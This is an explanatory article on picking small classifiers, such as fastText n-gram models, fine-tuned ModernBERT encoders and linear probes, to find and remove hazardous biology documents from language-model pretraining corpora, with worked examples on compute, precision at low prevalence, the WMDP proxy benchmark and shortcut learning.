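# Choosing a Small Classifier to Find Hazardous Documents in a Pretraining Corpus

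## What the student classifier has to do

A large language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. Some of those documents contain knowledge the developer doesn't want the model to have, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Pretraining data filtering means finding and removing these documents before training starts. An attacker who gets hold of the finished model then has to teach it the missing material, which is harder than extracting knowledge it already has.

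In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on a filtered corpus, then trained them further on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. (A token is a word or a fragment of a word.) The models improved on a test of hazardous biology but still scored below a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. However, filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous text that someone placed in the prompt.

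All this assumes that the developer can find the documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as the obstacles to doing so at scale. The choice of classifier affects all three.

### Why the teacher cannot read everything

A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents (over 400 million in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project), and the largest hold billions. Human experts can label a few thousand. A large language model with a careful written description of the hazard can label many more, often quite accurately, but running it over the whole corpus costs too much. So the expert or the large model, called the teacher, labels only a sample. The developer trains a small classifier, called the student, to reproduce the teacher's labels, then runs the student over every document in the corpus, which is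 called a full pass. The sample is much smaller than the corpus; O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their student on 198,184 documents.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process each token using the tokens around it. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and revises that list layer by layer. The parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Computation is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

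A transformer with P parameters needs about 2 × P × D FLOPs to read D tokens. Training takes more because it also involves computing how to adjust the parameters; O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32 × P × D. Their model had 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs. A teacher with 70 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model that labelled part of their sample, would need about 7.7 × 10²² FLOPs to read the same text once, roughly two and a half times as many as training their model took.

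Labelling with a large teacher takes a smaller share of the total compute when the developer is training a bigger model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, having a teacher of equal size read the corpus once takes about a quarter as much compute as the training run, by the same formulas. A rich developer could afford that, but would have to repeat the reading whenever it changed its definition of hazardous text. The researchers who have published on this have chosen smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, thought even a 9-billion-parameter labelling model prohibitively expensive to run over a whole corpus. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic's study of weapons-related text, used a much smaller model for the scan for the same reason.

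### Three families of student

N-gram models score a text from the words and short word sequences it contains and ignore word order beyond those sequences. The usual example is fastText, an open-source library that Facebook's AI researchers released in 2016. N-gram models need the least compute of the learned classifiers in common use. Chen and colleagues report that fastText takes orders of magnitude less compute than their small language model.

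Compact encoders are transformers of up to a few hundred million parameters that interpret each word using the words both before and after it. The developer takes an encoder that somebody else has pretrained and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on labelled examples until it can classify documents. ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to Google's BERT, is the usual choice. Its large version has 395 million parameters, so by the formula above it could process O'Brien and colleagues' whole corpus with about 1.4% of the compute used in their training run.

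A linear probe is a weighted sum that the developer fits on a model's embeddings while leaving the model unchanged, or "frozen". The probe takes almost no compute to run, but the model has to produce embeddings for every document, so a full pass over the corpus takes essentially as much compute as running the model alone. Rathi and Radford built their student this way, on top of a 224-million-parameter model that they had pretrained for the purpose.

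### Counting errors when hazards are rare

A student gives each document a score, and the developer removes every document that scores above a threshold. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and papers often report it alone.

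How these numbers relate depends on prevalence, the share of documents in the corpus that are hazardous. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one document in 1,000 in the corpus is hazardous. The table shows the classifier's results on a million documents from that corpus and on a balanced test set, which has equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents.

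| | Corpus sample | Balanced test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous documents flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless documents | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 9,990 | 10 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.97 |

The classifier is the same in every column. In the corpus, it flags more than ten harmless documents for each hazardous one, though a developer who reads "F1 of 0.97" in a paper might expect most flagged documents to be hazardous. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless document in a thousand.

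Low precision can do damage even though the filter in the example discards only 1% of the harmless text, because the discarded documents are not a random sample. A classifier for dangerous virology makes its mistakes on ordinary virology, immunology and medicine. If 2% of the corpus concerns biology or medicine and all 9,990 false positives fall there, the filter removes half of that literature. Real filters probably do less damage than this worst case. When Rathi and Radford removed medical text, their models performed slightly worse on biology questions and no worse on more distant subjects.

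The classifier will also miss some hazardous documents, and in a large corpus there will be many of them. In a corpus of 400 million documents at the same prevalence, a classifier with 95% recall would leave 20,000 hazardous documents in the training data.

The prevalence of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and no one has published a good measurement for a biological hazard. The closest numbers are the shares of documents that filters flag. In O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus, a keyword list alone flagged 8.42% of documents, and the same list followed by a ModernBERT classifier at a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.94%. Both shares include false alarms and leave out the hazardous documents the filter missed, so neither measures prevalence. The worked example flags 1.09% of documents at a prevalence of only 0.1%, so a flagged share near 1% could mean that hazards are fairly common and the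 classifier is precise, or that hazards are rare and most flags are false alarms. Other developers' numbers would help, but their model cards often omit how much data they filtered and how much compute the filtering used, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Proxy knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

Testing a filter directly would require researchers to collect dangerous documents and publish what the model could no longer do. To avoid this, most studies use proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful material that stands in for the dangerous kind.

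The standard source is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker would proceed. The questions cover moderately hazardous topics such as reverse genetics, the methods for reconstructing viruses in the laboratory. They leave out general biology, such as the role of mitochondria, which is worth keeping, and instructions for making a weapon, which are more hazardous. Each question covers a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous knowledge, on the theory that a model without this intermediate knowledge will also lack most of the more dangerous knowledge.

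Li and colleagues tested the theory with 122 biosecurity questions that they had removed during writing as too sensitive to publish. Two language models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure that erased the public material from the models. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more sensitive facts, though it comes from two models and concerns answering questions, not building anything. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together.

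The format also has a weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore also report results on the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

WMDP is more directly useful to the student because it includes labelled documents, 24,453 containing biological proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. Nearly all are scientific papers. A web corpus also contains lectures, news articles and exam questions, and a student trained only on papers may not recognise the same knowledge in those forms.

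One reason to accept a proxy is that the material is not unsafe in itself, so EleutherAI could be fairly open about its data and results. Another is model size. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they removed medicine and tried to keep biology. But medicine is a broad and common subject, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Results on medicine may therefore overstate how well a filter would work on a narrow target.

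### Removing documents or removing tokens

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared that with filtering only the hazardous tokens, either by loss masking or by replacement. In loss masking, the model still reads the hazardous tokens as context, but training ignores its predictions of them. Replacement also swaps each hazardous token for a placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the hazardous tokens it reads. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

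The argument for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents is that a model can learn a lot from a little text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from passages quoted in English web pages. Removing such passages by deleting whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text.

Rathi and Radford found that replacing tokens weakened a model's medical ability much more than removing whole documents. After token replacement, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document removal, the fraction was about 1/30. When they varied the filtering threshold on a smaller model, token filtering did less harm to biology for the same loss of medical ability. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused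 ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, while the token-filtered models did not.

These gains are for medicine, which many web pages mention in passing. Token removal probably saves less harmless text when a hazard appears mostly in specialist papers. It also requires the student to score every token. Encoders and probes can do this because they work from an embedding of each token in context, but an n-gram model normally gives one score for a whole text. Getting token labels is a smaller problem. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting students were only slightly worse than those trained on true token labels.

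### The questions that decide the choice

Compute comes first because it can rule out a whole family of classifiers. Running an encoder or a probe over the full corpus takes FLOPs in proportion to the model's parameters times the corpus's tokens, so the developer has to know what share of the training budget the filter may use. The developer then compares the students that fit within that share by their recall at a tolerable false-positive rate. To do this, it decides how much harmless text it can accept losing, and from which subjects, sets each student's threshold to match, and compares how many hazardous documents each one catches.

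If specialist terms such as strain names and laboratory methods distinguish hazardous documents from harmless ones, a model that counts words may find most of the hazardous ones. If the two kinds of document share the same words, the student needs to take account of the surrounding text. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which can appear on a page about virology or one about computer security.

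The choice of classifier also depends on how often the definition of the hazard will change. It may change because experts revise their lists, the developer decides to cover a second weapon type, or reviewers of flagged documents find that the teacher's instructions were too broad. Each change requires new labels, a retrained student and usually another full pass over the corpus. The three families differ a good deal in how much of the earlier work the developer can reuse.

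## Building an n-gram baseline with fastText

Because an n-gram model takes little compute, it makes sense to build one first and then measure how many more hazardous documents a larger student catches. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin et al., 2016) tested fastText on eight public datasets and found it slightly more accurate than two neural networks of the time and slightly less accurate than a third, deeper one.

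### From text to score

fastText starts by splitting the text into words. It then lists the n-grams, which are sequences of neighbouring words up to a chosen length (a sequence of two is a bigram). Every word in the model's vocabulary has its own row of numbers, or vector, in a look-up table. There are far too many n-grams to give each one a row, so fastText uses the hashing trick: a fixed rule, the hash function, assigns each n-gram to one of a limited number of shared rows, called buckets. The program looks up the vectors for all the words and n-grams in the text, averages them, and passes the average through a linear layer, which gives one score per class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In symbols:

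probabilities = f(B A x)

Here x records how large a share of the text each word or n-gram makes up, A is the look-up table, B is the linear layer and f is the softmax. Training starts from scratch, with no pretrained word vectors, and adjusts A and B together to minimise

−(1/N) Σ yₙ log f(B A xₙ)

over N labelled documents, where yₙ marks the correct class of document n. The sum shrinks as the model gives the correct class a higher probability.

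Suppose a developer wants to find recipes and uses words, bigrams and vectors of only two numbers. For the text "knead the dough", the table might hold these invented values:

| Word or bigram | Vector | Recipe score minus "other" score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| knead | (2.0, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| the | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| dough | (1.5, −1.2) | 4.2 |
| knead the | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 |
| the dough | (0.5, −0.3) | 1.3 |

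The five vectors average (1.0, −0.2). If the linear layer uses weights (1.5, −0.5) to score "recipe" and (−0.5, 0.5) to score "other", the scores are 1.6 and −0.6. The difference is 2.2, and the probability that the text is a recipe is 1 / (1 + e^−2.2), or 0.90.

The last column shows the difference that each row would produce on its own, and those differences also average 2.2. So with two classes, fastText in effect gives each word and n-gram one fixed weight and averages the weights. The developer can easily inspect the model by sorting the vocabulary by weight and reading the top of the list.

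Averaging can hide a short hazardous passage in a long document. Suppose the weights in a 100-word passage average 4, which on its own gives a probability of 98%. If the passage sits in a 2,000-word page whose other weights average −1, the page averages −0.75 and gets a probability of 32%. The developer can score long documents in pieces and keep the highest score, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

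### What the settings do

Few developers publish the full settings of their fastText classifiers. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) lists them for two classifiers, one that finds mathematics and one that finds web pages about programming. Essential AI trained each on 500,000 positive examples and 500,000 random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
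| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer | Whitespace | Splits text at spaces only, so "virus" and "virus," are different words |
| Longest word n-gram | 4 | Longer n-grams capture more word order and need more buckets |
| Vector size | 128 | Sets the length of every row in the table |
| Buckets | 1,000,000 | More buckets mean fewer n-grams sharing a row, and more memory |
| Minimum count | 10 | Drops words that occur fewer than ten times in the training data |
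| Epochs | 2 | Sets how many times training goes through the examples |

Longer n-grams usually help. In tests by Joulin and colleagues, adding bigrams raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On a much harder task, choosing a photo's tag from about 312,000 possibilities, bigrams raised the share of correct top predictions from 41.1% to 46.1%.

In a filter with two classes, vector size mainly affects memory. The score depends only on one weight per word or n-gram, and vectors of a single number can already express any set of weights, though larger vectors may change how training goes. Joulin and colleagues used vectors of ten numbers in their accuracy tests. At four bytes per number, a million buckets of 128 numbers take about 0.5 gigabytes, and 100 million take 51. With vectors of ten numbers, 100 million buckets take 4 gigabytes.

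The memory is better used for buckets, because n-grams that share a bucket also share a weight. Joulin and colleagues used 10 million buckets for bigrams and 100 million for anything longer. A million documents of 500 words each contain about 1.5 billion sequences of two to four words. If 200 million of those are distinct, a million buckets hold about 200 unrelated phrases each, and 100 million buckets hold about two. When a rare hazardous phrase shares a bucket with common harmless ones, the common phrases largely set the weight and the model loses the signal. A harmless phrase can also pick up a high weight from a hazardous one. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), the paper behind the hashing trick, proves that interference between separately hashed groups of features is negligible with high probability. That result is reassuring for sums over many features, but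 less so for a single phrase that shares a bucket with common ones. Single words avoid the problem because each has its own row.

Essential AI tested its fastText mathematics classifier on a sample of 104.6 million web pages. It chose 42 web addresses whose pages were at least 90% mathematical and measured how many of the 16,199 pages under those addresses the classifier found. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 74.6% of them and flagged 3.8% of the whole sample. At a threshold of 0.1, it found 98.5% but flagged 47.9% of the sample. The project's teacher, a 32-billion-parameter language model, found 98.0% and flagged 0.5% of the sample. Essential AI estimates that less than 0.5% of Common Crawl is mathematics, which would mean that at most about 13% of the pages fastText flagged at the 0.5 threshold were mathematical.

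Essential AI calls these classifiers simple baselines, and a more careful developer could probably do better. The team used a plain whitespace tokenizer and did not train iteratively, which involves running the classifier, checking what it flags, adding new examples and training again. Essential AI cites two earlier projects, DeepSeekMath and OpenCoder, as evidence that iterative training and a better tokenizer both help on mathematics and code.

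### Rare and unseen technical terms

A technical term can be close to conclusive evidence that a document is hazardous. Ordinary web pages almost never name a particular viral strain or an obscure laboratory method, so if a term appears in 200 hazardous training documents and no harmless ones, no harmless example lowers its weight during training. However, fastText averages over the whole text, so a single mention in a long page changes the score only slightly, and the term helps most in documents that repeat it. A keyword list would flag the page after one mention.

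The minimum count can remove such terms altogether. In a training set of a million documents, a minimum of ten mostly removes typos and junk. If the developer has only a few thousand hazardous examples, the same setting may delete the strain names that matter most, so a lower minimum is safer.

A word that never occurred in training has no row in the table, so it contributes nothing by itself. The n-grams that contain it are still hashed into buckets, but any weights there come from other phrases and are noise.

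Character n-grams are one way to handle words that never appeared in training. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) broke each word into overlapping sequences of three to six characters, gave each sequence a vector, and represented the word as the sum of those vectors. Markers for the start and end of a word keep the "her" inside "where" separate from the word "her". If "parvovirus" never appeared in training, its vector would still include the vector for "virus", learned from other words.

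Bojanowski and colleagues compared the method's word-similarity scores with human ratings. Adding fragments raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.47 on rare English words and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.71 on common ones. Fragments also improved results on analogies that tested grammar, but not on those that tested meaning. These tests concern word vectors, not classifiers, but they suggest that fragments help when a word's spelling indicates its meaning. Biology has many such words. The names of virus families end in "-viridae", and those of many enzymes end in "-ase". Fragments should help little with gene symbols and catalogue numbers. They can also mislead, since "antivirus" contains most of the fragments of "virus".

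*Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) describes a variant that adds a word's own vector to the average of its fragment vectors, and suggests it for rare and misspelled words. This could help with scanned papers, which often contain recognition errors. fastText also hashes the fragments into buckets (Bojanowski and colleagues used 2 million), so some of them collide.

A subword tokenizer such as byte-pair encoding (BPE), which many language models use, splits rare words into common pieces before fastText runs, so almost no word is entirely new. fastText then treats each piece as a word. If "parvovirus" becomes "par", "vo" and "virus", a three-piece n-gram represents the whole word. But four pieces may cover only one or two technical words, so the developer needs longer n-grams, and therefore more buckets, to capture the same amount of context.

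### What averaging loses

The sentences "the virus laboratory bought a computer" and "the laboratory bought a computer virus" contain the same six words, so a model that uses only single words must give them the same score, even though the first is about virology and the second is about malicious software. Bigrams separate them, because "virus laboratory" occurs only in the first and "computer virus" only in the second.

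Bigrams do not help when the deciding words are further apart. A security article might explain that a program copies itself from file to file "like a flu virus invading a cell". The bigram "flu virus" is strong evidence for virology, which is the wrong label here. fastText can still classify the page correctly if the rest contains many words such as "password" and "download". Averaging therefore works fairly well for deciding what a long page is about.

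fastText works less well when hazardous and harmless documents have the same subject. A laboratory protocol, a news story about it and a safety review that criticises it may share most of their technical terms. They differ in their amount of usable detail and their claims about the method. Some of these differences show up in short phrases, such as a protocol's units and quantities, but the rest are spread over sentences that fastText reduces to a list of n-grams.

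### A task where n-grams win

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared how well all three families of student decide whether an item on a receipt belongs to a category such as milk or granulated sugar. For each of six categories, Beskorovainyi generated 700 matching names and 950 misleading ones that shared words with them, such as "icing sugar" or "coconut milk". Some names had abbreviations, missing spaces or swapped letters. The models learned from 80% of the names and classified the rest, with five random splits per category, which gave 30 comparisons between any two models.

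The n-gram models were logistic regressions, which give each feature one weight much as two-class fastText does. One used sequences of three to five characters and another used single words. For the encoder, Beskorovainyi fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 67 million parameters. The linear probe was a logistic regression on embeddings from MiniLM, a frozen encoder with 23 million parameters.

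| Model | Mean F1 | Names per second on a CPU | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character n-grams | 0.997 | 38,272 | 38 KiB |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 0.993 | 82 | 255 MiB |
| Probe on frozen MiniLM | 0.970 | 299 | 87 MiB |
| Single words | 0.966 | 193,826 | 7 KiB |

The character model beat DistilBERT in 18 of the 30 comparisons, lost 3 and tied 9. The average gap was about one test item, so the two were nearly equal in accuracy, but DistilBERT was about 460 times slower. A graphics processor or optimised software would narrow that ratio, but Beskorovainyi did not measure by how much. The probe lost to the character model all 30 times, mostly because it missed true matches (its recall was 0.956 and its precision 0.984). Beskorovainyi's explanation is that general-purpose embeddings do not separate a target from lookalikes that share its key words.

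Beskorovainyi acknowledges that the synthetic data favour the winning character model. The noise in the data changes individual letters, which leaves many character sequences intact but can turn a whole word into an unknown one. When Beskorovainyi replaced this noise with changes to whole words, the character model's lead over the word models shrank from about 3 points to about 0.5. Most matching names also contained a grade word that never appeared in the misleading names. Removing that word lowered the word models' scores by 1.0 to 1.35 points and the character model's by 0.2.

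Product names also suit n-gram models because they contain only a few words, nearly all of them informative, so averaging dilutes little. They have no sentences, and so no distant words to relate to each other. Adding two- and three-word sequences to the single words changed F1 by no more than 0.3 points, which confirms that word order hardly mattered. A hazardous document, however, may run to thousands of words and differ from a harmless one mainly in how it uses them. The study is good evidence that character sequences cope with damaged or abbreviated terms, but weak evidence that they could replace an encoder on scientific papers.

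### Learning the source instead of the subject

A student can also score well through shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that correlate with the label in its training data but have little to do with the real task. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found a clear case in a popular fake-news dataset. Its 21,417 genuine articles all came from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Linear models using words and bigrams reached an F1 of about 0.99.

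Verma removed the topic labels, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, and F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Also deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered it only to 0.926. Words that predicted genuine articles included "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video" and "featured" predicted fake ones. The models had learned the publishers' house styles, which are spread over the whole vocabulary, so deleting a few telltale words cannot remove them.

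Verma then trained on some topics and tested on others. For the best linear model, average precision, which measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives across all thresholds, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. F1 fell further, from 0.99 to 0.81, but Verma attributes most of that fall to fake articles being rarer in the new test set. A fine-tuned DistilBERT did worse. Its average precision fell from 1.00 to 0.87, and its F1 fell from 0.9995 to 0.26 because it labelled almost everything fake. Testing only on held-out articles from the training topics would not have revealed this failure. On a separate collection of short political claims, all the models did barely better than guessing.

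Verma's test used one dataset and one encoder with standard settings, and the political claims were much shorter than the training articles. Still, the encoder relied on the shortcut more heavily than the linear model did, so a stronger student may still rely on shortcuts.

A hazard filter can easily have the same flaw. If the hazardous examples are WMDP's papers and the harmless ones are random web pages, the student can separate them using "et al.", "Figure 2" and the usual section headings. It would then flag harmless papers in every field and miss a hazardous method in a forum post, but still score very well on a test set built the same way.

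Essential AI's programming classifier may have had a similar mismatch. Its positive examples were documentation from sites that distribute software packages, and the test pages came from GitHub, Stack Overflow, technical forums and similar sites. The classifier found only 25.2% of those pages while flagging 6.4% of the sample. Essential AI did not investigate the cause, but documentation and forum threads about the same code look very different.

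The quality filters that developers use on pretraining data often have training sets like this. For *GneissWeb*, Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used two fastText classifiers to help select about 10 trillion tokens of good text. They took one from an earlier dataset, DCLM, where it was trained on instruction-formatted data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They trained the other themselves. Its positive examples were 190,000 synthetic texts written by the language model Mixtral and 10,000 web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated highly for educational value. Its negative examples were 200,000 web pages with low ratings. Since 95% of the positives came from one model, the classifier could score well just by detecting Mixtral's style.

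Gohari and colleagues found that models trained on GneissWeb scored an average of 2.73 percentage points higher across 11 benchmarks than models trained on the original dataset. That gain is weak evidence about the fastText classifiers alone, because it reflects the combined effect of several filters and a deduplication step. A shortcut may also do less harm in a quality filter than in a hazard filter, since a clear textbook style is part of what the developer wants.

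The best way to keep a hazard filter from learning features unrelated to the hazard is to match the two classes in everything else. For example, WMDP's general-biology papers are better negatives for its hazardous papers than random web pages. The developer also needs hazardous examples in other formats, which the teacher can find by labelling a sample of the corpus. Testing on a source held out entirely from training gives a more realistic estimate of performance than a random split. Reading the most heavily weighted n-grams takes only a few minutes and can show whether the classifier has learned irrelevant features.

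Verma also recommends training on 1–2% of the data as a test, because a very high score from so few examples suggests that the model is using a shallow cue. In the fake-news dataset, 543 articles were enough for an F1 of 0.93. The test is harder to interpret for hazards, because a few specialist terms may be a shallow cue and also a valid way to identify hazardous documents.

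## Fine-tuning a compact encoder such as ModernBERT

A fastText model gives "virus" the same weight in every document, but a compact encoder computes an embedding for each occurrence from the surrounding words. The encoder can therefore separate some documents that share nearly all their vocabulary.

### From tokens to a score

An encoder, like any transformer, revises each token's embedding layer by layer. The main step in each layer is attention, which adds to each token's embedding a weighted average of information from other tokens. The layer multiplies every embedding by three learned matrices to get three vectors, known as the query q, the key k and the value v. Then, for token i:

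weight on token j = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

information added to token i = Σⱼ (weight on token j) × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. In the sentence "the laboratory bought a computer virus", if the scores for "virus" before the softmax are 2 for "computer", 1 each for "laboratory" and "virus" itself, and −1 for each of the other three words, the weights are about 53% for "computer", 20% each for "laboratory" and "virus", and 3% for each of the rest. More than half of what the layer adds to "virus" then comes from "computer". Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, with different matrices, and then passes every token through a small network of its own.

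The models behind chatbots are decoders, in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "the virus laboratory bought a computer", a decoder computes its embedding of "virus" without using "laboratory". A decoder can still classify text, because its last token draws on everything earlier, but the encoder's two-way attention seems to help. According to *NeoMME* (2026), the Ettin project trained encoders and decoders of matching shape on the same data, and the encoders did better at classification.

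Encoders learn to use context during pretraining, usually through masked language modelling. The developer hides some of the tokens (30% for ModernBERT) and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides.

To turn the embeddings into a score, the developer adds a classification head. The head takes a single vector h that stands for the whole text, which is either the average of all the token embeddings or the embedding of a special token at the start. It then computes

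score = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Some heads put one more layer before this step, as in the French encoders of *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026).

Full fine-tuning adjusts the head and every parameter of the encoder together, to minimise

−[y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)]

averaged over the training examples, where y is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless. This can change what the encoder computes. Pretraining gives a general encoder little reason to separate a usable laboratory protocol from a news story about the same experiment. Fine-tuning can alter the attention weights until quantities and instructions have a strong effect on h. The price is that the embeddings change too, so the developer cannot reuse them when the definition of the hazard changes.

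Fine-tuning takes little compute. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, fine-tuned a classifier built on ModernBERT-large with 2,818 short texts on one consumer graphics card. However, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, found ModernBERT particularly sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. Several of their ModernBERT runs on a question-answering task never converged, while the older designs they tested did not have this problem. A developer should try several learning rates and random seeds before concluding that an encoder is not good enough.

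### ModernBERT's design

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) introduced ModernBERT in two sizes. The base model has 149 million parameters, 22 layers and 768-dimensional embeddings. The large model has 395 million parameters, 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional embeddings. Both have a context window of 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for the original BERT.

BERT computes an attention weight for every pair of tokens in every layer, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. ModernBERT does this only in every third layer (the global layers). In the other layers (the local layers), each token attends only to a 128-token window around it. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a global layer computes about 67 million weights and a local layer about 1 million. Words thousands of tokens apart can still affect each other, but only through the global layers.

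Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model needs another way to represent position. BERT adds a learned vector for each position, up to a maximum of 512. ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, and the same rule applies at any length. Warner and colleagues trained the models on 1.7 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, then slowed the rotation in the global layers and trained on another 300 billion tokens to extend the window to 8,192.

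ModernBERT also removes padding. Most encoders process texts in batches and fill the shorter texts with empty tokens to match the longest. With padding, a batch of one 8,000-token document and nine 500-token documents would take up 80,000 positions for 12,500 real tokens. ModernBERT instead joins the documents end to end and blocks attention between them. This saves a lot of computation on web pages, which vary widely in length.

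ModernBERT's training data were mainly English web pages, code and scientific papers, and Warner and colleagues warn that the models do not transfer directly to other languages. A corpus in many languages needs a different encoder, such as mmBERT, which applies ModernBERT's recipe to more than 1,800 languages.

### How other encoders compare

The standard test for small encoders is GLUE, a set of tasks on single sentences and sentence pairs. The scores below for models from BERT-base upwards come from Warner and colleagues. Those for the other three models come from *ModernELECTRA* by Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), who trained EdgeCoder and copied the Ettin scores from the Ettin paper.

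| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | GLUE average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ettin, 32M version | 32 | 83.5 |
| EdgeCoder-31M | 31 | 86.0 |
| Ettin, 68M version | 68 | 87.2 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 183 | 88.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 | 88.4 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 | 90.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 434 | 91.4 |

DeBERTaV3, which Microsoft released in 2021, is slower than ModernBERT but is its closest rival on classification. It is pretrained to spot words that have been replaced with plausible alternatives. The table does not separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training data. To compare the designs, Antoun and colleagues trained a French ModernBERT on the same data as an existing French DeBERTaV3. The DeBERTaV3 model scored higher on all three classification tasks, by 0.5 points on product reviews, 0.3 on recognising paraphrases and 1.5 on deciding whether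 one sentence follows from another, even though the ModernBERT model had processed the data three times and the DeBERTaV3 model only once.

Accuracy falls slowly as encoders shrink, until they get very small. Shtopko and colleagues report that in the Ettin family, each doubling in size between 17 and 68 million parameters adds about four GLUE points, while going from 400 million to 1 billion adds only 0.8. EdgeCoder's lead over the Ettin model of the same size may be partly an artefact, because Shtopko and colleagues ran one random seed and started three of the eight tasks from a version of the model already adapted to a larger, related task.

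Larger decoders are not clearly better than ModernBERT. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) compared ModernBERT-base with five decoders of 1.2 to 7.2 billion parameters on two collections of patents. On the first collection, ModernBERT-base reached an F1 of 0.852, and the best decoder reached 0.860 with about 20 times as many parameters. On the second, ModernBERT-base reached 0.806, and the best decoder reached 0.819 with about 48 times as many.

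For a hazard filter, these gaps are probably smaller than the effect of the training examples. GLUE's texts are also very short, and ModernBERT has a clearer advantage on longer documents. Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026), in *Polish ModernBERT*, tested Polish models on long documents such as court rulings and plot summaries. Their ModernBERT models averaged 77.15 (base) and 78.49 (large), against 67.47 and 75.88 for models of the older RoBERTa design, which they had also extended to 8,000 tokens.

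### Long documents

English text in Khan and T's corpus has about 1.3 tokens per word, so ModernBERT's full window would hold roughly 6,300 words and a 512-token window about 390. Some developers use a short window to save memory or because their training examples are short. The simplest way to handle a document that exceeds the window is to truncate it, scoring only the beginning.

Khan and T tested how truncation affects Laya, a public classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and is limited to 512 tokens in its released settings. They placed a short passage containing the answer at different points in 1,800-token documents of filler. When the passage fell beyond the cut, Laya was right 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not the passage was visible. The confidence of a student that truncates would likewise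 not show that it had missed the hazardous part of a document.

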